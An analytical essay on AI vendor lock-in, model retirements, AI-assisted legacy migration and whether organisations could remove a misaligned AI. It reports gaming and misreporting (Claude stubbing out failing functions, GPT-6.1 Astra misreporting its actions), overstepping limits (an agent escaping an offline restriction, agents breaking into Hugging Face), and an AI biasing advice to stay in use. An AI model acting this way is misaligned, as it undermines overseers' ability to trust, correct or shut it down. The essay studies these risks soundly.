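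Kim concludes that routing layers make migrations smaller, but the evidence is weak. Only 3% of migrations took place in code that already had a routing layer, and the median change there added 20 lines, compared with eight in code without one. That difference doesn't refute Kim's claim either, because developers of complicated applications have more reason to install a routing layer. The State Department's chatbot, which already offered several models when the government banned Claude, is better evidence that routing layers help.

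Vendors also stop their customers from keeping a model for decades. A bank that owns a COBOL program can run it for 60 years, but the customer of a hosted model has to stop using it when the vendor shuts it down. Anthropic retired every Claude 3 model between October 2025 and April 2026. OpenAI scheduled six older models, including GPT-4, for shutdown on a single day in October 2026. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids these deadlines, and could end up with a model as outdated as the bank's COBOL program.

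Users sometimes resist a model's retirement. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, including some who had come to treat the older model as a companion, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, again over protests, although it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. OpenAI fully controlled GPT-4o and had a newer model to offer, but a small group of determined users helped delay the older model's removal by six months.

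Most model retirements attract less attention. OpenAI was due to remove GPT-5.4 from Codex, its programming tool, on 31 August 2026 for people who signed in through ChatGPT. According to *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, these users could switch models by changing one setting, though the post advised them to test the new model first.

Frequent model retirements could make organisations better at replacement. Verint has had to change models about once a year and now has a method that it plans to use on its other products. However, Kim found little sign of learning among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements. They missed the deadline 73% of the time at both the first retirement and later ones, though the median time to a fix fell from 45 days to 22. Practice seems to help organisations that use it to build tests and procedures, and most of these projects probably did not do this.

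### How many customers change vendor

Few customers leave a vendor when it retires their model. Among the migrations in Kim's study that named a new model, 8% moved to another vendor, while 16% added a second vendor and kept the first. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites a similar rate from other sources, with 11% of teams changing vendor in a year, though the definition of a team is unclear.

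Such low switching rates do not prove that customers are locked in, since customers may prefer the vendor's next model. The Assistants API would allow a comparison like Greenstein's, because its customers had to rewrite their code even if they stayed with OpenAI. If they left much more often than customers who only had to change a model's name, switching costs would probably explain part of why customers usually stay.

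Some customers do switch vendors when the savings are large enough. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). This shows that a company relying heavily on AI can switch, but it doesn't show how much the move cost or how typical it was.

Executives disagree about how hard it would be to switch AI vendors. In Zapier's survey, 89% thought they could do it within a month, although eCommerceNews reports that for companies that tried, the experience didn't match their expectations. In IBM's survey, 71% said that switching their main vendor or model would be difficult. Both could be true if switching is difficult but takes less than a month, but neither survey measured an actual migration.

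Many organisations now use several vendors. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that the share of large companies using at least three model families rose from 68% to 81% in about a year. The bank JPMorgan built a portal that lets more than 200,000 employees use outside models and can switch between them. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that applications on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers many models through one interface, commonly use several models.

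Using several vendors makes replacement easier only if their models can do each other's jobs. A company might use one vendor's model to write code, another's to assess claims and a third's to search documents. It would then have no backup for any of them, and might have to prepare for three sets of model retirements. A better test than counting vendors would be to send a week of the claims work to the second-choice model and count the errors.

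The features also change at different speeds. Approval may take about as long in an AI system's fifth year as in its first, while stored history and undeclared consumers can accumulate every month. If the accumulating features make up most of the switching cost, replacement will keep getting harder, even though each new model is easy to connect. Otherwise, the switching cost may stay flatter over time, as Greenstein suggested for mainframes.

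| Feature | Effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts tuned to one model | Make replacement harder, often only slightly | Moderate: several experiments and Verint's migration |
| Agents | Make replacement harder | Moderate: Kim's code changes and the Pentagon's experience |
| Fine-tuning | Makes replacement harder, especially if the examples are lost | Moderate: consistent with how it works, but only 62 cases |
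| Memory held by the vendor | Makes replacement harder if customers cannot export it | Weak: mostly argument and synthetic tests |
| Undeclared consumers of the output | Make both replacement and removal harder | Moderate for older systems; unmeasured for language models |
| Required approval | Delays replacement | Moderate: the Pentagon and Verint, with no separate cost |
| Work that cannot stop | Makes both replacement and removal harder | Moderate: clear in benefit systems and banks, with little direct evidence for AI |
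| A surviving fallback | Makes removal much easier and gives more time for replacement | Moderate: US agencies and studies of lost access |
| Longer notice of retirement | Makes timely replacement more likely | Moderate: a strong association across only 13 retirements |
| Multi-year contracts | Make replacement more expensive before they expire | Weak: argument without data |
| A design that supports several models | Makes replacement easier but does little for removal | Moderate: the State Department and Bankdata; Kim's line counts do not settle it |

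## Whether AI makes old systems cheaper to replace

AI models can now read and write code, including COBOL. If they can do most of the work of a migration, the slow and expensive replacements of the past may be a poor guide to future costs. This applies to AI products too, because much of what surrounds a model in an organisation is ordinary software, which another AI could rewrite when the organisation wants to change supplier.

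### An announcement and a share price

Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (23 February 2026) claimed that teams using AI could modernise their COBOL in "quarters instead of years". According to the post, the most expensive step is working out what the old code does, and Claude Code can trace how data moves between programs and document forgotten rules. Staff would decide what to migrate first and whether the tests are good enough. The post is marketing and names no organisation that has completed a migration this way.

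Shares in IBM, which makes the mainframes that run much of the world's COBOL, fell 13.2% that day. The fall is weak evidence that migration has become cheap, because investors were guessing at IBM's future profits and the post included no measured migrations. ITdaily's *Anthropic* points out that IBM had already been using AI to rewrite COBOL for years. Even if investors were right about the profits, IBM could earn less because customers spend less on consultants, without any more banks leaving COBOL.

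ITPro reported that IBM disagreed with Anthropic, arguing that moving code does not reproduce decades of integration between hardware and software. IBM has an obvious interest in saying so, but a code translator could miss things such as Social Security's unwritten data conventions.

### How often translations are wrong

Translated code can run and still give wrong answers. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) found that 97.9% of the COBOL-to-Java translations from its two specialised models compiled, but only 81% of one model's translations and 84% of the other's passed testing.

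*IRONPROOF* (Blain, 2026) gives an example of how small such a mistake can be. A COBOL program taxes incomes up to and including 191,950 at 24%, and higher ones at 32%. If the translation uses "less than" instead of "less than or equal to", it still gives the right tax for incomes of 30,000, 75,000 and 150,000. But for an income of exactly 191,950, it gives a tax of 61,424 instead of 46,068.

Blain looked for such errors with a solver, a program that tries to find an input on which two pieces of code give different results, or to prove that none exists. In April 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 translated 94 COBOL programs that other people had written into Python. The solver proved 40 translations correct, found errors in 30 and reached no result for the other 24. It proved 98% of translations correct for 490 programs that Blain had written or generated, so a purpose-built benchmark can make translation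 look much easier than it is.

The error rate of about a third is a rough estimate. The 94 programs were probably simpler than most, because Blain's own rule-based translator and solver could already handle them. The solver also uses a simplified model of COBOL. When Blain ran 49 of the rule-based translator's supposedly proven translations against a real COBOL compiler, 24 gave different results, mainly because COBOL drops digits that do not fit in a field. The solver could not fully model any of 75 programs from two public collections of business software. Blain also declares a financial interest in the system.

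Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026), in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, used Claude Code to rewrite part of a shopping-mall management system that was in daily use. It moved 12 features from Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft discontinued in 2008, to C# in 59 minutes, at a cost of about $50. The researchers had listed 331 business rules and database operations in the old code. They ran both versions, compared what each stored in the database, and checked the business rules by hand. The new code matched the old on 70% of all the items, but on only 47% of those in complex features.

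In 94 of the 100 failures, the agent had left something out, and the other six were faulty code. For example, the new purchasing feature saved each request but never emailed the managers who had to approve it. The agent usually found rules that programmers had gathered in one place, and missed ones scattered through the code for individual screens. Omissions are hard to notice without a list of what the old system does, and here the engineer who maintained the system wrote that list. The agent had one attempt at each feature and no human feedback, so an ordinary project would probably do better.

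In *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues at American Express (2026) used AI mainly to improve the tests for a migration from COBOL to Java. They translated the code with fixed rules, then ran both versions on the same inputs, with stand-ins for databases and other outside systems. Software searched for inputs that reached untested branches. When the search stalled, an AI agent proposed the same change to both programs to open a blocked path. The system kept the change only if it let the tests reach more branches and the two programs' results still matched.

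On an internal program, the method covered 91.9% of the branches. A follow-up, *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (2026), used a program of 33,429 lines. Social Security has about 1,800 times as much COBOL. The paper also warns that agreement in its tests does not guarantee agreement in production. More computing power cannot fully solve this problem because, as *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) notes, no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent.

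None of these studies follows an organisation until it switches off the old system. They measure the quality of translated code, and translating code is only part of the cost of a migration.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a tool that runs JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language that requires programmers to release memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes, and the language Rust prevents many of these mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to move all 535,496 lines to Rust in 11 days in May 2026.

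Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. He then ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Typically one copy wrote code, two others looked for mistakes in it, and a fourth corrected them. At one point the code had about 16,000 compiler errors, and Claude removed some by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject such workarounds, and the workarounds stopped within hours. He accepted the port once it passed the whole test suite on every platform.

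Using the model would have cost about $165,000 at public prices, while Sumner estimates that the same work would have taken three engineers a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model, so his comparison is not independent. Willison (2026) found signs of the unreleased Rust version in his copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's claim that Anthropic already ships it to customers.

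The 11 days also leave out much of the checking. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, but Bun's Rust version was still a preview on 8 July. By then the team had completed 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 known regressions (faults the old version did not have). Counting from 3 May, the port took 11 of at least 66 days, about a sixth of the time.

Several conditions made this speed possible, and few of them hold for a benefits or payment system.

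| Condition | Bun | A typical benefits or payment system |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Over a million automated checks, in a language the port did not affect | Too few tests, especially of rare cases |
| Knowledge | The original author led the port | Many of the authors have retired |
| Source code | Complete and in one place | Large, and tied to other organisations' programs |
| Data | No customer records to move | Decades of records with unwritten conventions |
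| Faults | Users could keep the old version | People may miss a payment |
| Approval | Sumner could decide to merge | Managers, auditors or regulators must agree |

I think the tests mattered most, because they let Claude fail and retry thousands of times without a person judging each attempt. An agency without such tests could get new code just as quickly, but would not know whether it was correct.

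A benefits agency does have one advantage, a record of past payments to test against, but that record covers only cases that have already occurred and includes old mistakes.

### Where the time goes

Suppose a migration takes five years, and AI lets a team understand and translate the old code ten times faster. The numbers are invented, and the table gives the time in months.

| Phase | Without AI | First two phases ten times faster | Testing also twice as fast |
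|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 15 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Translation | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Testing | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Parallel running | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Approval | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 60 | 38.4 | 30.9 |

A tenfold improvement in the first two phases shortens the whole migration by only 36%. Even if they took no time at all, the other three would still take three years. In general, if the accelerated phases take up a fraction f of the original time T and become k times faster,

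new time = T × (1 − f + f/k).

A tenfold speedup in understanding and translation would cut five years to 18 months only if those tasks took up about 78% of the original time. Anthropic says that exploration and analysis consume most of the effort, but effort can differ from elapsed time. Running the old and new systems in parallel, for example, may take a year but occupy only a few people. An agency that wants to see an annual pension increase go through both systems has to wait for the increase, however fast its programmers are. AI may therefore reduce the cost of replacement by more than it reduces the time.

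If the cost also fell by 36%, the company in the earlier threshold example would have about 11 more months before replacing its AI stopped being worthwhile. The gain is small because the saving happens only once, while the 60% yearly growth continues. Repeated savings would slow that growth.

### When code arrives faster than people can check it

Faster translation could also leave reviewers with more to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review. By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

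Code review became a bottleneck, but the company kept up by having people review less. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, automated reviewers covered about 84% of pull requests. Pull requests the company labelled AI-written still took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge, after adjusting for size.

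The proportion of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, so there is no sign of a sudden fall in quality. But this measure misses faults that nobody has noticed. A payment agency that also reviewed less might finish its migration sooner but find errors only after they had affected people's payments. If it kept its review standards, it would have to wait for reviewers or train more of them.

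AI helped less with the company's older code, which is the closest match to a legacy system. When developers adopted AI, their output rose by 44% in code collections started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. The newer collections also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference. The company's oldest code dated from 2012, making it newer than most COBOL.

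### When the migration tool has to go too

Cheaper migration makes it easier to replace one AI supplier with another, because the new supplier's model can do the rewriting. But an organisation that has to stop using AI altogether loses the tool that made rewriting cheap. If a migration would cost £4 million with AI and £10 million without it, that organisation would have to pay £10 million.

Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5 for the Bun port. The model's 18-day suspension, which Gergely attributes to US export controls in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, is a mild example of how losing access to a model can disrupt a port. Sumner had already merged his, but a team halfway through a similar one would have had to wait or change models.

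An organisation could avoid some of this by using AI, while it still has it, to write ordinary software that does the same job. The Ethereum traders' programs, for example, kept trading when the models that helped write them were unavailable. An insurer might turn its simple claims rules into a conventional program and test it every month. This works for tasks whose rules people can write down. It would help much less with reading doctors' letters or judging whether a story is plausible, so the insurer would still need assessors for those tasks.

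### Code that nobody has studied

Companies are also producing new software that may be hard to replace later. Google's chief executive said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May. Both companies sell AI coding tools and reported these figures themselves, and neither figure measures how well anyone understands the code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label by the end of the study period.

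People may not read such code closely. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted changes to open-source projects were closed without explicit review. About two-thirds came from contributors who did not own the code they changed, and projects approved changes from contributors with little ownership faster than those from core members. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also cites research in which many AI-generated changes received no review.

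The evidence on how AI affects developers' understanding of code is mixed. He et al. cite one study in which AI weakened developers' understanding of their own code, and a controlled experiment in which later developers had no more trouble working on AI-assisted code than on other code. Both findings could be right, because code can be clear enough for someone else to work on even if the programmer who produced it with AI didn't learn from it. The quiz results from Shen and Tamkin's trial suggest that understanding also depends on how people use the AI.

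Bun's programmers should be able to maintain the port because Claude kept the structure of code they already knew. If nobody understands a COBOL program, translating it line by line into Java would make it easier to find programmers to maintain it, but they would still have to work out what it does.

AI could explain the code to programmers, so their poor understanding of it may do little harm while AI remains available, but it would make AI harder to remove. The programs would keep running when the AI was withdrawn, but when a law changed or a fault appeared, staff would have to study code they had never needed to read. An organisation that works without AI for a month each year, as suggested earlier, could use the time to test how well its programmers fix faults in code that AI wrote.

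## Whether the model carries over to a misaligned AI

After some years, an organisation may still have every right to switch its AI off, but no staff who can do the work without it and no programmers who understand its code. If it then learned that the AI might be misaligned, it might keep it anyway. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Organisations build AI into the work where it saves them most.
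2. The cost of removing it rises with time.
3. Clear evidence that the AI is misaligned may come late.
4. The people who decide whether to remove it bear much of the cost of removal.

If all four are true, the cost of removing the AI can grow larger than the harm decision-makers expect to avoid by removing it, and this can happen before they have good evidence of the danger. They then still have formal leverage over the AI but can no longer use it in practice.

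### Who argues this and who disagrees

Several works on AI risk make parts of this argument. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies and states that keep people in charge will lose out to those that hand decisions to AI, and that elections may continue but matter less. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) predicts a "gradual slide into dependence" in which people lose the skills they would need to shut AI down. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) argues that people may never agree on when things went wrong, and may not pay for expensive precautions until they get a clear warning.

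*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes that reversal could become practically impossible even after the risks are apparent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, come closest to distinguishing formal leverage from usable leverage. They write that an organisation may keep its legal authority and physical access but find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative.

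These writers differ in what they fear. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if every AI did what its owner asked, so removing a faulty one would not solve the problem. In one of Christiano's scenarios, military leaders give an order and the automated systems ignore it, which is a loss of formal leverage. The argument here concerns a case where the order would work but nobody gives it.

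Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, and much human work to become controlling it. They also think companies have commercial reasons to keep control, because a poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two accounts of gradual disempowerment, including one by Kulveit and colleagues, and notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress.

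Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene today. Sienicki and Sienicki do not think the loss of control is inevitable either, because independent fallbacks, retained expertise and tested procedures can keep down the cost of switching an AI off. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether organisations will pay for these safeguards while they seem unnecessary.

### Where organisations put AI

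The uses of AI that save a company the most money will tend to be the hardest to give up. A company looking for savings will start with work that employs many people. If it dismisses them, as the bank in the earlier example dismissed most of its underwriters, it saves their wages but loses the staff who could do the work without the AI. A tool that replaces nobody usually saves less and is easier to remove.

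Kulveit and colleagues list other pressures in the same direction. A company can copy an AI cheaply but needs years to train a person, and it pays social security contributions for its staff but not for its software. They also expect "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace. If an insurer expects AI to assess its claims in five years, it has little reason to train assessors now and students have little reason to choose the job, so the human fallback can start to shrink before the AI arrives.

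The pressure to adopt AI is weaker where there is less competition, as in a benefits agency. A regulator can also ban a use of AI for every company in a market, so that no company loses ground by complying. But companies abroad could still use it, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value is lost to a restriction, the more reason people have to get around it.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend keeping AI out of places where shutting it down would be extremely disruptive, such as critical infrastructure. If governments enforced this, the first premise would be false where it matters most. The Pentagon's use of Claude to help find targets suggests that at least one government will not wait for proof of safety when an AI is useful enough.

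### When everybody leaves at once

The evidence that costs rise over time is stronger for removing an AI than for replacing it, although nobody has measured how fast either cost grows. Most of this evidence also concerns organisations that leave an AI one at a time, which is easier than leaving together. Suppose fifty insurers use the same faulty AI, each would need 50 claims assessors to do without it, and 500 qualified people are looking for work. A single insurer could fill its posts immediately, but if all fifty removed the AI together, they would need 2,500 assessors and could fill only a fifth of the posts. Insurers that estimated their costs separately would miss this shortage.

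However, organisations do not have to restore the whole service immediately. Just as Congress settled for a flat $600 unemployment supplement in 2020, an insurer without AI could pay all small claims without assessing them and save its few assessors for the large ones. It would lose money to fraud, but it could keep operating while it trained more assessors.

### How late the evidence comes

Christiano argues that a clear warning may not come in time, because if developers are good at catching small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones to persuade everyone else of the danger. He also doubts that tests for good behaviour would catch an AI that seeks influence, since appearing well behaved would be its best way to gain influence.

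So far, though, some evidence of misbehaviour has become public while most organisations could still do without AI agents. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an agent that OpenAI was training on 20 September 2026. The agent was supposed to work offline, but it got around the restriction and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face.

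The manager of a claims department cannot learn from such incidents how likely the department's own AI is to cause serious harm. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that it is misaligned, and then sees an incident that is five times as likely with a misaligned AI as with a sound one. Her estimate should rise to about 5%. A second, independent incident would raise it to 20%, and a third to 56%. In the earlier threshold example, the company would replace its AI after five years only if it put the chance of a loss above 10%, and after eight years only if it put that chance above 43%. If she treats the chance of misalignment as the chance of a loss, she would act after two incidents at five years and after three at eight years.

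The additional delay is therefore only one incident, which matters little if incidents are frequent and small but could be fatal if the third one is the catastrophe. The calculation also assumes that she can interpret what she sees. If the developer corrects the AI after the first incident and a year passes without another, the correction may have worked, or the AI may have become better at passing tests. She would need other evidence to tell which, such as an examination of the model's internal workings.

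### Who pays for removal

Removing an AI can be very expensive and still cost less than a catastrophe. Suppose removing an AI from a country's banks would cost £50 billion, and leaving it in place risks a financial collapse that would cost the country £2 trillion. Removal is worthwhile for the country if the chance of collapse is above 2.5%.

If the banks had to pay the whole £50 billion but would bear only £200 billion of the losses from a collapse, removal would be worthwhile for them only if they put the chance of collapse above 25%. Between 2.5% and 25%, the country would gain from removal but the banks would refuse. This is the third degree of path dependence if somebody could arrange the removal cheaply enough. The government could close the gap by paying £45 billion of the cost, because the banks would then pay £5 billion and should agree at 2.5%.

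The fourth premise does not hold for every decision-maker. The president who ordered agencies to drop Claude did not have to rebuild any workflows, but some of the people who had to rebuild them delayed. A government can move the decision to someone who does not have to do the work of switching, but it still needs the help of people who do.

Users may also resist. Hendrycks and colleagues expect some AIs to gain fans who oppose shutting them down, as GPT-4o later did. A politician who removed a popular AI would lose votes, while the people who benefited might never know they had escaped harm.

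Hendrycks and colleagues also propose an international off-switch that would let countries deactivate AI systems together. This would mainly add formal leverage, because using it would interrupt the same payments and hospital services as any other shutdown. But it would remove one deterrent to a shutdown, because a country would no longer have to switch off its AI alone and fall behind its rivals.

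### When every model has the same fault

If only one developer's model is misaligned, its customers can switch to another developer's. But if the leading models all have the same fault, a customer who switches between them pays the switching costs and still has a misaligned model.

Suppose keeping a suspect AI carries an expected loss of £10 million, replacing it costs £2 million, and removing it costs £9 million, including the benefits lost. Let s be the chance that the substitute has the same fault if the first AI has it. Replacement is then the better choice if

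2 + 10s < 9, which means s < 0.7.

Above 70%, removal is better. This ignores any new faults that the substitute might bring.

Models may share some faults. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, developers build new models on their most successful old ones, and rivals imitate them. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that systems with the same data or instructions may make the same errors at the same time.

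Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and occasionally hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. People wrote about it widely, and their writing became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1. The harm was slight, and imitating a character on request is different from pursuing the wrong goal without being asked. But the case shows that a pattern of behaviour can spread to other developers' models even if those developers never intended to copy it.

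Even models from the same company differ. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. An organisation might therefore be able to return to an older, weaker model that lacks the fault or is less able to act on it. This would cost more than switching to another leading model, because the older model does less, but it could cost much less than removing AI altogether. It would work only if somebody still offered the older model, and vendors usually retire models within a few years.

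Nobody knows how large s is for serious misalignment. Developers could help estimate it by running one another's safety tests and publishing which failures their models share.

### How Japan gave up its reactors

Japan shows that a country can stop using a technology it depends on heavily. In the 2010 financial year, its 54 nuclear reactors produced between 25% and 30% of its electricity, depending on how it is counted. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The country's other reactors stopped one after another, and by May 2012 none was running. Two restarted that summer but stopped again in September 2013, and Japan then produced no nuclear power for almost two years.

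Power companies burned imported gas, oil and coal instead. The Japanese government estimated the extra fuel cost at about ¥3.6 trillion in the 2013 financial year, roughly ¥28,000 per resident, or 0.7% of the country's economic output. Household electricity prices rose by about a quarter between 2010 and 2014, partly because fuel itself became more expensive. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that higher electricity prices led people to use less energy and caused additional deaths in very cold weather.

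The Japanese accepted this burden after a disaster that everyone could see. Their experience is good evidence that a society can remove an embedded technology, but weak evidence that it would do so on a warning alone.

Japan could also fall back on spare fossil-fuel plants, and in the summer of 2011 the government made large users around Tokyo and in the north-east cut their peak electricity demand by 15%. A country whose insurers, banks and hospitals had dismissed the people who did the work before AI would have no such fallback.

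Japan's rules also helped shut the reactors down. A Japanese reactor has to stop for inspection about every 13 months. After the accident, the operator had to pass new safety checks before restarting it, and in practice also needed the agreement of local governments. Nobody had to order the whole fleet to close, because each reactor stayed off until somebody approved its return. AI systems usually run until somebody decides to stop them, so they stay on while people are unsure or disagree. A government could reverse this default for dangerous uses by approving them for only one year at a time.

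The first reactor restarted under the new rules in August 2015. By the end of 2025, 14 had restarted, but nuclear power still provided less than a tenth of Japan's electricity. The restarts were slow, but they were possible because the operators had kept the reactors and many of the staff. An organisation that removes an AI as a precaution could also bring it back if the fears proved wrong, probably much faster than it could rebuild a department of experienced people.

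### Removing the riskiest uses first

An organisation can remove some of its AI and keep the rest. The table gives invented figures for an insurer that uses one AI for four jobs.

| Use of the AI | Cost of removal | Expected harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Paying claims without human approval | £1m | £9m |
| Changing customers' bank details | £2m | £6m |
| Assessing claims | £12m | £4m |
| Drafting letters | £5m | £1m |
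| Total | £20m | £20m |

If the insurer considers only complete removal, it has no clear reason to act, because it would spend £20 million to avoid £20 million of expected harm. But removing just the first two uses would avoid three-quarters of that harm for £3 million. The AI could still recommend payments, but a person would have to make them.

Partial removal is less effective if the harms are connected. An AI that cannot pay claims might still influence, through its assessments, who gets paid. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that routine approval without meaningful scrutiny offers limited protection, so a clerk who approves 400 recommendations a day would add little protection. The insurer would have to keep enough people with the time and skill to disagree with the AI. Keeping them would also rebuild part of the insurer's fallback, which would make the AI's remaining uses easier to remove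 later.

### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model did not always accurately disclose what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

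This shows that a developer can act on test results before any customer is harmed. But withholding a model, as OpenAI did, is much easier than withdrawing one. No customer had built anything on GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody had to rewrite an agent or rehire staff. Customers only missed an improvement, and OpenAI lost the revenue it had hoped to earn. If OpenAI had found the same faults after two years of use, it would have had to weigh them against the disruption to everyone who relied on the model.

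In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, and began to reverse it three days later. The reversal was easy because the previous version was still available and nobody had had time to depend on the new one. The two cases suggest that developers can most easily hold back or withdraw a model just before its release and in the days after, so thorough tests are most useful then.

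OpenAI's response to the agent that got online in September is a better test of whether a developer will give up something it already uses. According to Mint, the company stopped training its most powerful models, evaluating them, and running them with tools until it had taken further precautions. OpenAI bore at least part of the resulting loss itself. The pause is also evidence against the assumption that progress will be uninterrupted, although pausing temporarily is a much smaller step than removing a system permanently.

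The shelved model also shows why customers might not want a fault corrected. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at persisting with difficult tasks, and Mint reports that OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one that stayed within its authorised limits. If the model's persistence is connected to its exceeding those limits, correcting the fault would also take away persistence that customers value, and those who had come to rely on it might prefer to keep the faulty version.

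### Where the comparison with COBOL fails

An organisation can become unable to leave a system without anybody having planned it, as happened with COBOL. The same could happen with AI even if the AI did nothing to encourage it. But the owners of old software rarely think it might cause a catastrophe, so we cannot infer from their delays in replacing it how they would behave if they did. The record of COBOL may therefore make people look more passive than they would be about a dangerous AI.

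AI also improves each year, while an old payment program does roughly what it always did. As an AI improves, its users lose more by giving it up, so the continuing cost of removal grows even if they add no new connections. A more capable AI can also do more damage if it is misaligned, which gives users more reason to remove it. Yearly improvement may also give users regular practice at replacing one AI with another, which the owners of COBOL programs almost never get.

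Unlike old software, an AI can advise the people deciding whether to keep it. Managers may well ask it what it would cost to do without AI and how worried they should be. Suppose removing the AI would cost £4 million and keeping it would cause an expected £10 million of harm, so removal is worthwhile. If the AI's advice puts the cost at £6 million and the harm at £5 million, the managers will keep it. This could happen without the AI planning to protect itself. It might have learned in training to give answers that people like, and managers who depend on a system like to hear that it is safe. The managers could ask their own staff for a separate estimate, provided some of them still understood the work. Asking another developer's model would help less if it had learned the same habit.

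Unlike a COBOL program, an AI can help replace itself, at least by writing ordinary software to take over its simpler work. If the organisation suspected the AI of misalignment, it would have to check this software carefully, so it should ask for the software before it has any such suspicion.

The largest difference is that an AI agent can act on its own. A COBOL program can't interfere with its owner's plan to retire it, but an agent that can send messages, change files and run other programs might. The history of old software doesn't show how often that would happen or how to prevent it. The organisation would have to cut off the agent's access before starting the migration, then search for anything it had left running and check the code it had written. These steps add to the cost of removal, and the organisation might have to take them within hours, which would leave no time to run the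 old and new systems in parallel.
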